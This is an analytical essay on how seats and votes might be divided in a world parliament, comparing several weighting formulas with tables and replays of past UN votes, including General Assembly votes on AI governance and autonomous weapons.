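An assembly that makes law should ideally divide seats by number of residents, because its laws would apply to everyone living in a country. But a state could then gain seats for people it does not allow to vote. The American constitution originally counted three fifths of the enslaved population when dividing seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholding states more power. A world parliament that counted foreign workers but let only citizens vote would repeat this in a milder form, so the treaty should also define who may vote.

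Stateless people, of whom the UN's refugee agency counts more than 4 million, depend entirely on that rule. The roughly one million Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh would add about a twentieth of a seat to Bangladesh's share in Bummel's house, but they cannot vote there, and Myanmar denies most of them citizenship. If the treaty counted only citizens, they would not affect the number of seats either. Bummel proposes three special delegates each for indigenous peoples, young people and local authorities, and would allow more such groups. Stateless people could be one of them, but their delegates could only speak and sit on committees, not vote.

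## Who gains and who loses under each formula

Governments would judge each formula partly by the share of votes it gives them. The table compares five states, the 128 least populous states combined and the remaining 60. All the columns use UN population projections for 2026. The base plus proportional column shows Bummel's 800-seat house, which gives each state two seats and divides the rest by population. The three-factor column averages each state's shares of population, world GDP and membership, as Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose. Its GDP figures are their 2017 ones, except the 11.2 percent share for the 128 small states, which comes from Bummel.

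| | Equal votes | Population | Base plus proportional | Square root | Three-factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 17.9% | 9.8% | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| China | 0.5% | 17.1% | 9.3% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Nigeria | 0.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| France | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| The 128 least populous states | 66.3% | 8.6% | 35.8% | 30.7% | 28.7% |
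| The other 60 states | 31.1% | 48.5% | 40.4% | 55.1% | 40.9% |

Giving every state an equal vote is the worst rule for all five named states and by far the best for the 128 small ones. The small states would lose about half of their combined share under each of the three compromise formulas, and seven eighths of it if seats were allocated by population alone.

### Which states prefer which rule

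The five larger states would not agree on a replacement for equal votes. India, China and Nigeria do best if only population counts, while the United States and France do best under the three-factor formula. The three-factor formula gives the United States almost twice as many votes as the population rule does.

India and China also have different next-best choices if they cannot have a population rule. India's is Bummel's house, while China's is the three-factor formula, because China's economy was about three times the size of India's on the 2017 figures. An alliance between them for more votes could therefore break up as soon as negotiators turned to compromises.

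For any two formulas, one can work out the population at which a state would get the same share from both. Under the square-root rule, a state with population p gets √p/R of the votes, where R is the sum of all the states' square roots, about 832,000. Under the population rule it gets p/P, where P is the members' total population of 8.254 billion. The two shares are equal when √p = P/R, which gives a population of about 98 million. Similar calculations, before rounding to whole seats, give these results:

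| Rule | Compared with | States that get more from it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Equal votes | About 37, with more than 43 million people each |
| Square root | Equal votes | About 69, with more than 18.6 million each |
| Square root | Population | 177, with fewer than 98 million each |
| Square root | Base plus proportional | Those with between 5.6 million and 282 million |

Only 16 states would get more votes under the population rule than under the square-root rule, but they have about two thirds of the world's people. If each government had one vote and backed whichever rule gave its state the larger share, the square-root rule would win by 177 to 16. If the world's people voted on the same basis, the population rule would win by about two to one.

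As the last row of the table shows, Bummel's formula gives more than the square root does to both the four largest states (India, China, the United States and Indonesia) and more than 70 of the smallest. The large states gain because half of his seats follow population exactly, and the small ones gain because of the two guaranteed seats. Tuvalu's share would be about 20 times as large under Bummel's formula as under the square root. The Netherlands, also one of the 128 small states, would do better with the square root, so those states would not necessarily negotiate as a group.

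States near the average population of 43 million would have a similar share of the votes under most of these rules. Argentina, with about 46 million people, would have between 0.50 and 0.61 percent under four of the five rules and 0.81 percent under the square-root rule. A state of exactly average size gets about one and a half times as large a share under the square-root rule as it would if votes were equal or proportional to population, so middle-sized states are the rule's natural supporters. Poland, which campaigned for the square-root rule in the EU, would have 0.74 percent of the votes in a world assembly that used it and 0.46 percent in a proportional one.

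Wealth affects how some states fare. Kenya, with 59 million people, would gain votes under the population rule but lose them under the three-factor formula, because its economy is much too small to make up for the two thirds of its equal share that it gives up. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, would lose votes under every reform. It would lose least under the three-factor formula, which gives it 0.42 percent of the votes, compared with 0.36 percent under the square root rule and 0.11 percent under the population rule.

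A purely financial rule would favour rich countries much more. *The Global Democratic Deficit*, a 2026 working paper from the World Inequality Lab, studies institutions in which votes have a fixed price. It calculates that, relative to GDP, voting power in the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs high-income ones, which hold 70 percent of the votes. About 70 percent of IMF and World Bank funds go to countries aligned with the G7. Voting power may not be the reason, since governments that agree with the G7 may also be readier to accept its loan conditions. But the pattern gives poorer states a reason to care about the economic term even if their own loss of votes looks small.

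The five permanent members of the Security Council would all have a larger share of the General Assembly's votes under any of the four alternatives than they have now. Each of them can block an amendment to the UN Charter by refusing to ratify it. Their voting shares would give them no reason to refuse, although they might still do so to keep the Assembly weak. Two thirds of the members, or 129 states, must also ratify an amendment, but even the square-root rule, which has the most winners, would increase the voting shares of only about 69. Supporters of any of these formulas would have to offer some 60 other states something besides votes.

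### How the shares would change by 2050 and 2100

A formula based on population would keep moving votes between countries long after the negotiators had gone home. The shares below come from the UN's 2024 projections:

| Share of world population | 2026 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| China | 17.0% | 13.0% | 6.2% |
| United States | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

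China accounts for most of the change. Its population would fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). India's population would peak at about 1.7 billion in the early 2060s and then shrink by 12 percent, as ThePrint (2024) reports, but India would remain the most populous country throughout. Nigeria's population would double to about 477 million and overtake that of the United States.

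In a proportional house of 800, China would drop from 137 seats to about 50 by 2100, and Nigeria would rise from 24 to about 37. Formulas that favour small states would make this change smaller. China now has 5.8 times as many people as Nigeria and would have 1.3 times as many in 2100. Under the square-root rule, China would go from having 2.4 times as many votes as Nigeria to 1.15 times as many, while under equal votes the two countries would remain level.

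A treaty that fixed today's seat numbers instead of a formula would become very unfair as populations changed. If China kept 137 seats and Nigeria 24, a Chinese person in 2100 would have more than four times the representation of a Nigerian, although people in both countries had equal representation at the start. China would then have a strong interest in keeping the old numbers.

Under the draft Charter amendment by Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the first world census would take place within ten years of the amendment taking effect, with another every ten years after that. The Assembly would have two years after each census to reallocate the seats, and until the first reallocation it would use the latest UN population figures. Ten years is a reasonable interval. In a proportional house, China would lose about 14 seats per decade up to 2050, which is noticeable but would not transform the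 balance of power between censuses.

The weak point is that the Assembly itself would have to make each reallocation, which could lead to delays like those at the IMF. After the 1920 census, the United States Congress failed to reallocate seats in the House of Representatives for the rest of the decade because rural states feared losing seats to the growing cities. Leaving the calculation to a statistical office would avoid such delays.

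Even automatic updates would not keep every government content with the formula. China does better today under the population rule than under the three-factor formula. If its share of world GDP stayed at the 2017 level, the three-factor formula would become better for China once its share of world population fell below about 8.7 percent, which the UN projects will happen between 2050 and 2100. A Chinese government thinking that far ahead would hesitate to insist on population alone. Nigeria would have the opposite incentive, and could accept a modest share now in return for regular recounts.

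The exact figures for 2100 are very uncertain, though. The UN's 2024 projections have the world's population peaking in the mid-2080s at 10.3 billion, but a decade earlier the UN put the chance of any peak this century at about 30 percent. Its 2019 projections gave Nigeria 733 million people in 2100, over 250 million more than the 2024 projections do.

A paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author projects an earlier peak in world population, at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). In the paper, birth rates are falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them. A smaller world total need not change any country's share, but an unexpectedly fast fall in African birth rates would limit Nigeria's gains. Given this uncertainty, the treaty should include a rule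 for recounting populations rather than rely on projections.

### Replaying past votes

Different shares matter only if they lead to different decisions. One way to test this is to apply another formula's weights to each government's vote in past General Assembly votes and see whether the results change.

Researchers began comparing formulas systematically during the Cold War. Newcombe, Wert and Newcombe (1971), in *Comparison of Weighted Voting Formulas for the United Nations*, examined how each formula would balance the main blocs, drawing on earlier work that included Clark and Sohn's plan, Penrose's papers and a 1963 US State Department study. *Alternative pasts* (1977) examined how often each bloc would have won past votes under a weighted formula, using a published collection of roll calls from 1946 to 1973.

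The 1977 study also set out what a good formula should do. Several of its criteria separate the five rules clearly:

- Weights should follow data that change over time. Equal votes fail this test, and the other four rules pass.
- Three or four nations should not have more than half of the votes. All five rules pass. Even under the population rule, the four largest states have only 43 percent.
- A country's total weight should stay the same if it splits or merges with another. Only the population rule passes.
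- If all nations became equally rich per person, votes should follow population. The population rule passes, but the three-factor formula fails because of its equal share for every state.
- Countries should if possible gain votes for good things, such as health and education, and not for population growth or military spending. None of the five does this well, and the population rule directly rewards growth.

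The population rule does best on this list, but two further criteria concerned the political result. The West, the Soviet bloc and the Afro-Asian states had to have roughly equal weights, and each would have had to win a reasonable number of past votes. *Alternative pasts* mentions that one motive for weighted voting at the time was to stop the Assembly from turning further against the West and Israel. A formula chosen to balance those three blocs would have lost its purpose within 15 years, when the Soviet bloc collapsed, but its weights might have remained in the Charter long afterwards.

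On 7 July 2017, 122 states, 120 of them UN members, adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands, which voted against. Suppose the vote is replayed with only UN members, all 73 members that did not support the treaty vote no, and a simple majority is enough. If each member has one vote, the treaty still passes, with 62 percent in favour.

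Lopez-Claros and colleagues give 2017 figures for 17 of those 73 states, among them the United States, China, India, Russia, Pakistan and Japan. The 17 alone had 54.6 percent of the population of all UN members and 72 percent of their combined GDP. The most that the supporters could have had is therefore:

| Weights | Largest possible share in favour | Result with a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
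| Equal votes | 62.2% | passes |
| Population | 45.4% | fails |
| Three-factor | 45.2% | fails |

The treaty would have failed for a different reason under each formula. India and China account for two thirds of the opposing population in this calculation, so the result would change if they supported the treaty. Under the three-factor formula, the opposition is spread more widely, across the rich countries as well as India and China.

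Replays like this assume that governments would have voted the same way on the same proposals under a different rule. *Alternative pasts* states this assumption openly, but it is doubtful. The nuclear-armed states had little reason to attend a conference at which they were certain to lose. With votes weighted by population, they might have come and won changes to the text, or the supporters might have written a treaty that India could accept. A replay therefore measures how well existing decisions suit a different majority, but it is a much weaker guide to what an assembly with that majority would decide.

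Roll calls are also a selective sample, because the General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. Some of the votes it does hold are so lopsided that no plausible weights would reverse them, such as the 2018 vote against the American embargo on Cuba. A formula that reversed a tenth of contested votes would therefore reverse a much smaller share of all decisions. The reversed decisions could still include the most important ones, since governments that expect to lose tend to insist on a vote when they care about the result.

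### What citizens prefer

Governments would negotiate the formula, but citizens might disagree with them. The most detailed evidence on what people want from the UN comes from an experiment by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*. In 2019 they surveyed 7,610 people online in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States.

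Each person chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine ways, including how countries share the votes, how large a majority a decision needs, who appoints the delegates and whether some countries have a veto. This design can separate the effects of the features. If people choose versions with elected delegates more often, whatever the other features are, the elected delegates are probably attracting support. The design is also more informative than asking about each reform alone, because people have to accept some features they dislike to get others they want.

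Ghassim and colleagues found that people's preferences depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence, most clearly in the case of the veto. They explain in Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* that people in China, Russia and the United States tended to support the veto their governments already have, while people in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present arrangement. But both groups favoured giving a veto to other major countries as well. Many people apparently accept special rights for large or important states, which is hard to reconcile with either equal votes for states or an equal say for every person.

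Support for elected representatives was less divided. Respondents preferred a second chamber of national parliamentarians to the present system, and they "clearly prefer" one with directly elected members, according to the summary in Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* (2022). The least popular option in all six countries was to make UN decisions binding only on states that accept them voluntarily. People who want binding decisions have more reason to care how the votes are divided, because their own country could be outvoted and have to obey.

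The choice of countries limits what the survey can show about seats and votes. All six have at least 45 million people, so the sample includes nobody from the 128 small states that would lose most from a change. The researchers recruited people who had signed up to online survey panels and matched the samples to each country's population by age, gender and region. But people who join these panels in India, for example, are probably richer and better educated than most Indians.

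Ghassim and Pauli (2024) asked a broader question in a larger study, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, which surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned each respondent one of four descriptions: a world government with no further details, a democratic one, one that would deal only with global issues such as climate change, or a democratic one that would deal only with such issues.

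Clear majorities across the 17 countries supported the versions with a description. A majority rejected the version without one if each country counted equally, but not if larger countries counted for more. The same answers thus led to different results under two of the rules in the table at the start of this section.

Support for a democratic world government was generally higher in more populous countries. Ghassim and Pauli had considered beforehand why support might be higher in either large or small countries. People in large countries might expect more influence under a world government, especially one with a parliament based on population, while people in small countries might hope that size would matter less than it does now. The results fit the idea that people in large countries expect to gain, but they do not prove it, because support was also higher in poorer, weaker and less free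 countries, and these characteristics overlap. The question also did not specify how countries would share the seats.

The United States was the exception, since no version won majority support there. Its voting share does not seem to explain this, because that share would be larger under every alternative in the table than it is in the General Assembly today. But by joining a world government, the United States would give up much more than a vote in the Assembly, including some of its freedom to act alone. Even the three-factor formula, which would give it 16 times its present share of the votes, might not persuade it to join.

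## What the formulas would change in decisions about AI values

A world assembly voting on the values that AI systems should follow might decide whether chatbots may help people criticise their government, whether they should discuss religion the same way in every country, or whether weapons may pick their own targets. The United States and China would watch such votes closely, because their companies make most of the leading models.

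### The states that produce AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for AI research, counts "notable" models by country. The count comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which selects models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France and the United Kingdom produced one each. On this measure the UN has six AI-producing states. (Hong Kong also produced one model, but it has no seat of its own.)

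The number of models from each country is only a rough guide to who matters in AI. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. The chart by country covers only selected places and may omit a few states that have produced a model or two. The count treats a minor model the same as the most capable one.

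The table shows the six states' combined share of the votes under each rule. The three-factor figures average shares of population, GDP and membership. They are approximate throughout because they combine 2026 populations with 2017 GDP.

| | Equal votes | Population | Base plus proportional | Square root | Three-factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1.0% | 21.3% | 11.8% | 6.8% | 19.8% |
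| South Korea, Canada, France and United Kingdom | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| All six | 3.1% | 24.1% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 24.4% |

No rule gives the six states a majority, or even the third of the votes needed to block a two-thirds decision. If a decision needs four fifths of the votes, as binding law would under the draft second UN Charter, just over 20 percent can block it. The United States and China together would have enough votes to do this under the population rule. They would fall just short under the three-factor formula, though newer GDP figures might change that.

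Together, the six have almost the same share of votes under the population rule and the three-factor formula, but the two rules divide that share very differently among them. China has four times as many votes as the United States under the population rule and 1.4 times as many under the three-factor formula. On the economic factor alone, the United States leads with 20.0 percent to China's 16.9 percent.

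The American and Chinese governments would therefore want different rules even if they agreed that AI-producing states deserve more influence. If the American government mainly wanted not to be outvoted by China, it might prefer one vote per state, the only one of the five rules that gives both countries the same number of votes.

### Recorded votes on AI, counted again

The General Assembly has not voted on a list of values for AI systems, but it has held several recorded votes on related questions. Recounting those votes with other weights shows which disagreements the voting rule could decide. The rule makes no difference when nobody contests a decision. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and it would have passed under any formula.

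Four recorded votes had a known group of opponents:

- In 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on these weapons and report on them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) names the opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia.
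- In the session that began in 2025, 118 states supported a resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons systems that use AI. The United Nations lists nine opponents, including the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, and 44 abstentions.
- In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States had asked for the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in opposing the appointments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.
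- In November 2026 the Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports.

For the Russian draft, 36 of the 57 opponents can be identified if all 27 members of the European Union voted as Ireland's statement on their behalf implies. The others are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay. The table gives the opponents' share of the votes of all 193 members:

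| Vote | Opponents counted | Equal votes | Population | Three-factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 5 | 2.6% | 20.4% | 10% |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 9 | 4.7% | 8.9% | 14% |
| Scientific panel, 2026 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| Russian draft, 2026 | 36 of 57 | 18.7% | 13.1% | 27% |

When the United States opposes something, the three-factor formula gives the opposition much more weight than a count of people does. In 2023, a count of people gave the opposition more weight than the formula did, because India, one of the opponents, has more people than the 36 identified opponents of the Russian draft combined.

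The vote on the scientific panel would have had the same result under every rule. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Even if the other 115 supporters were the smallest states that could have voted yes, the panel would have won at least 85 percent of the votes cast under the population rule and about 80 percent under the three-factor formula. If China had abstained, those minimums would drop to about 63 and 72 percent, still enough for an ordinary decision. India was not one of the two opponents, so whether it voted yes, abstained or stayed away does not affect the result.

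### When India or China abstains

Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, members that abstain do not count as voting. With one vote per state, a single abstention hardly matters, but under the population rule an Indian abstention removes 17.9 percent of the votes from the count. The 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons shows how much this could matter, because India voted against it and China abstained. These are the largest shares of the vote it could have won, treating every state not named as an opponent or abstainer as a supporter where the numbers allow:

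| | Equal votes | Population | Three-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| India against, China abstaining (the actual vote) | 97% | 75% | 87% |
| Both abstaining | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Both against | 96% | 62% | 77% |

If India had abstained, the resolution would have looked almost unanimous under all three rules. If China had joined India in opposing it, support would have fallen below two thirds under the population rule but could still have cleared that threshold under the three-factor formula.

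A treaty could instead require two thirds of all votes, including those of states that abstain or are absent. An abstention would then have the same effect as a vote against. Under the population rule, the 2023 resolution would have failed this test even though China did not oppose it, because its supporters had at most 60 percent of the members' total population. With one vote per state, it would have passed, because the supporters were 85 percent of all members. In an assembly weighted by population, how abstentions are counted could therefore matter as much as the threshold.

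The UN General Assembly now gives each country one vote, so its totals don't reflect most of these differences. On 1 December 2025 it adopted another resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The total would be the same whether two of the opponents were Belarus and Niger or India and China.

The Russian draft is a better test of the formulas because it divided the members much more evenly. It would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Sputnik, the Russian state agency, reports in *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) that the text also opposes making AI the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. Sputnik gives 42 abstentions, not 47, but this does not affect the share of votes cast. The European Union objected that the draft tried to influence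 a separate UN process before its talks had properly begun, and the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

News reports of the vote do not say what India and China did. The next table therefore compares three possibilities. It treats all the other states that are not among the 36 identified opponents as average in size and wealth for that group, so the figures are estimates:

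| India and China | Equal votes | Population | Three-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in favour | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| Both abstaining | 58% | 57% | 45% |
| Both against | 58% | 33% | 34% |

If every country's vote counts equally, the result is 79 to 57 regardless of which countries are on each side. If India and China both supported the draft, it would pass under all three rules. If both abstained, it would still pass under the population rule but would probably fail under the three-factor formula, because the United States, Japan and the European Union would hold much of the remaining weight. If both opposed it, it would fail under both weighted rules.

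These votes support only limited conclusions. The texts were mostly requests for reports, panels and further talks, which governments can support without committing to much. A binding standard would probably attract more opposition. Canada said its objections to the Russian draft were mainly about procedure, so it might support similar values in another text. As with the nuclear weapons treaty, governments might also have negotiated a different text if votes had been weighted differently.

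### A survey question under each rule

An elected assembly might follow public opinion more closely than governments do. The following illustration uses a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries. Stanford's 2025 AI Index picked out three of the most positive countries and three of the least. Most people in China (83 percent), Indonesia (80 percent) and Thailand (77 percent) said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Far fewer agreed in Canada (40 percent), the United States (39 percent) and the Netherlands (36 percent).

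The average under a rule is the sum of each country's answer multiplied by its voting weight, divided by the six countries' total weight. In the first column of the table below, each country's delegates split in the same proportions as its people. In the second, all of a country's delegates vote with its majority.

| Rule | Delegates divide as people do | Bloc voting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59% | 50% |
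| Three-factor | 65% | 60% |
| Square root | 68% | 68% |
| Base plus proportional | 73% | 78% |
| Population | 74% | 81% |

If each country's delegates split the way its people do, a proposal based on the positive view of AI wins a simple majority under every rule. With a two-thirds threshold, it passes under the population, base-plus-proportional and square-root rules and fails under the other two. The results differ more between rules if each country votes as a bloc. Equal votes produce a three-to-three tie, while the population rule gives China alone nearly two thirds of the votes.

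The six countries are at the extremes of the survey, so these averages don't measure world opinion. They also leave out India, which would have a large effect. If India were added to the six, a ten-point rise in the share of Indians with a positive view would raise the average by 4 points under the population rule, 2.5 under the three-factor formula and 1.4 under equal votes. Another weakness is that Ipsos interviews people online, and in China, Indonesia and Thailand its respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. A population rule would give their answers the weight of hundreds of millions of people whom the survey did not reach.

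The arithmetic also shows when the choice of rule can change a decision. Let xᵢ be the share of people in country i who favour a proposal, wᵢ the country's share of the votes under one rule and vᵢ its share under another. If delegates divide as their people do, the two results differ by

the sum of (wᵢ − vᵢ) × xᵢ over all countries.

A change of rule does not affect overall support for a proposal if opinion is the same everywhere, or if the countries that gain votes are, on average, exactly as favourable as those that lose them. A ban on AI systems that help people build biological weapons might have 85 to 95 percent support in every country, and then overall support would stay within that range under any rule.

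The choice of formula changes a decision when opinion differs systematically between large and small countries, or between rich and poor ones, and the voting threshold lies between the results the two formulas produce. The Asian and Western countries in the illustration differ in this way in their optimism about AI. An assembly deciding how cautious AI systems should be could easily reach a different answer under the population rule than under the three-factor formula.

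### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN has already divided seats on an AI body among people from different countries without using any of these formulas. The body is a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates. He explains in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates first.

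The resolution that created the panel asks for geographical balance, without fixing a number of seats for each region, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The panel must therefore include at least 20 nationalities. The Republic reports that two members are American, two are Chinese and one is Russian. The table compares this with a division of 40 seats by two of the formulas, rounded to whole seats:

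| | Scientific panel | Population | Three-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| India | at most 2 | 7 | 3 |

Compared with a division by population, the limit of two removes most of India's and China's seats but has little effect on the United States. The limit is easier to defend for a panel of experts than for a parliament, because the panel assesses research on the opportunities and risks of AI and has no power to decide what AI systems should do. A seventh Chinese or Indian scientist would probably add less to its work than the first scientist from a country with no member.

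Governments still cared about nationality. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. China urged the panel to make its work reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In the debate, the United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling disagreements. Those procedures may matter more than the number of seats, because if the panel works by consensus, two members could hold up a finding that the other 38 accept.

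The American representative called the panel and a related series of talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That objection was not about the distribution of seats, so giving Americans more seats would presumably not have resolved it.

### Votes according to stakes

The formulas give a country the same weight on every question. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should instead be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how strongly it affects their interests. On this view, equal votes are right only when everyone's stakes are about equal.

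Suppose ten people vote on a rule. Six would each gain 1 unit of well-being from it, and four would each lose 3. With equal votes, the rule passes by 6 to 4, although the losses total 12 units and the gains only 6. If each person's votes match their stake, the rule fails by 12 to 6. In general, if people vote for their own interests and have votes in proportion to their stakes, a simple majority passes exactly those proposals that do more good than harm, because the votes for and against are proportional to the total gain and the total loss.

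For a state, the principle gives a weight of

population × average stake per person.

If the average stake is the same everywhere, this formula is the same as the population rule. If the average American had more than about four times as much at stake as the average Indian, the United States would get more votes than India. Schwartzberg's formula for the Food and Agriculture Organization, which counts each country's agricultural workforce, is an early attempt to include stakes.

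The available evidence suggests that India would get fewer votes on AI if they were divided by the number of AI users than it would under the population rule. It would get more only if more than 17.9 percent of the world's AI users were Indian. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that India had the second-largest share of Claude's use, 7.2 percent, behind the United States with 21.6 percent. These figures measure use rather than users, and they cover one product that Anthropic does not offer in China. If votes followed these figures, the United States would have three times as many as India, whereas under the population rule India has more than four times as many as the United States.

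India's share would still be about 14 times its current share in the General Assembly, and it would grow as more Indians used AI. If Indians ever used AI as much per person as Americans do, India would regain the full advantage of its large population. Counting users might therefore suit an Indian government that expected rapid growth, but it would give India less influence in the early years, when the assembly might set the basic standards.

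Counting users has worse problems than its effect on India. People who never use AI can still have a great deal at stake, such as a translator who loses work to it or a villager in a war zone where armies use autonomous weapons. And if a company left a country to avoid its laws, the country would lose users and therefore some of its votes on rules for that company.

AI-producing states could claim large stakes too, since a strict standard might cause their companies to lose money and their workers to lose jobs. But the principle does not support giving them votes in proportion to the number of models they make, which would give the United States more than half of the votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are concerned with the interests of individuals, so a company's losses count only as far as they affect people, including workers and shareholders. Those people may live in many countries.

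Stakes also change from one question to the next. Indians might have unusually large stakes in how well AI systems handle Indian languages, and South Koreans in rules for weapons on their border. An assembly would have to estimate stakes separately for each proposal, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle is a good way to criticise a voting rule, because it shows whose interests the rule neglects, but it would be much harder to write into a treaty than a formula that uses population.

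### Votes and control over AI companies

Even a perfectly fair vote would not by itself change an AI model. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of them. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan would have no vote under any formula that counts only UN member states.

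The talks on autonomous weapons show how little a large majority can achieve against the states that make a technology. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling on a separate group of states meeting in Geneva to complete the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). A year later those talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

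Those talks work by consensus, so they are better evidence that a veto is powerful than that voting is weak. A world assembly that could make binding law would at least remove the veto. It would still need the American and Chinese governments to enforce its decisions on their own companies, and either could refuse. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company had trained a model to follow the agreed values, because developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. They could test the model's behavior, but only in some of the situations it will encounter.

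The best reply is that AI companies need customers. Almost four fifths of the people in UN member states live outside the United States and China. Their governments could agree on a standard and ban the sale of AI systems that don't meet it. They would need to control access to their own markets, but not the laboratories. Many governments already regulate imported cars and medicines this way.

This would work best for models that stay on a company's own computers. In 2025 developers released 45 of the 95 notable models mainly through an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. The company can then change the model's behaviour for every user, or give users in different countries different versions. The second most common method was to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, with no limits on their use. Anyone can download and alter such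 a model, and the developer could not recall the copies if a vote required it.

The reply also depends on which states are in the majority. With one vote per state, members with only 3.4 percent of the world's people could pass an ordinary decision, and most AI companies could afford to lose those customers. A standard backed by India, the European Union, Japan and Brazil would be far more expensive to ignore. Population weights would favour coalitions with many potential users, and the three-factor formula would favour coalitions with more money to spend. The economic term would therefore be useful in a dispute with AI companies, but it would also strengthen the United States, the state most likely to side with the companies.
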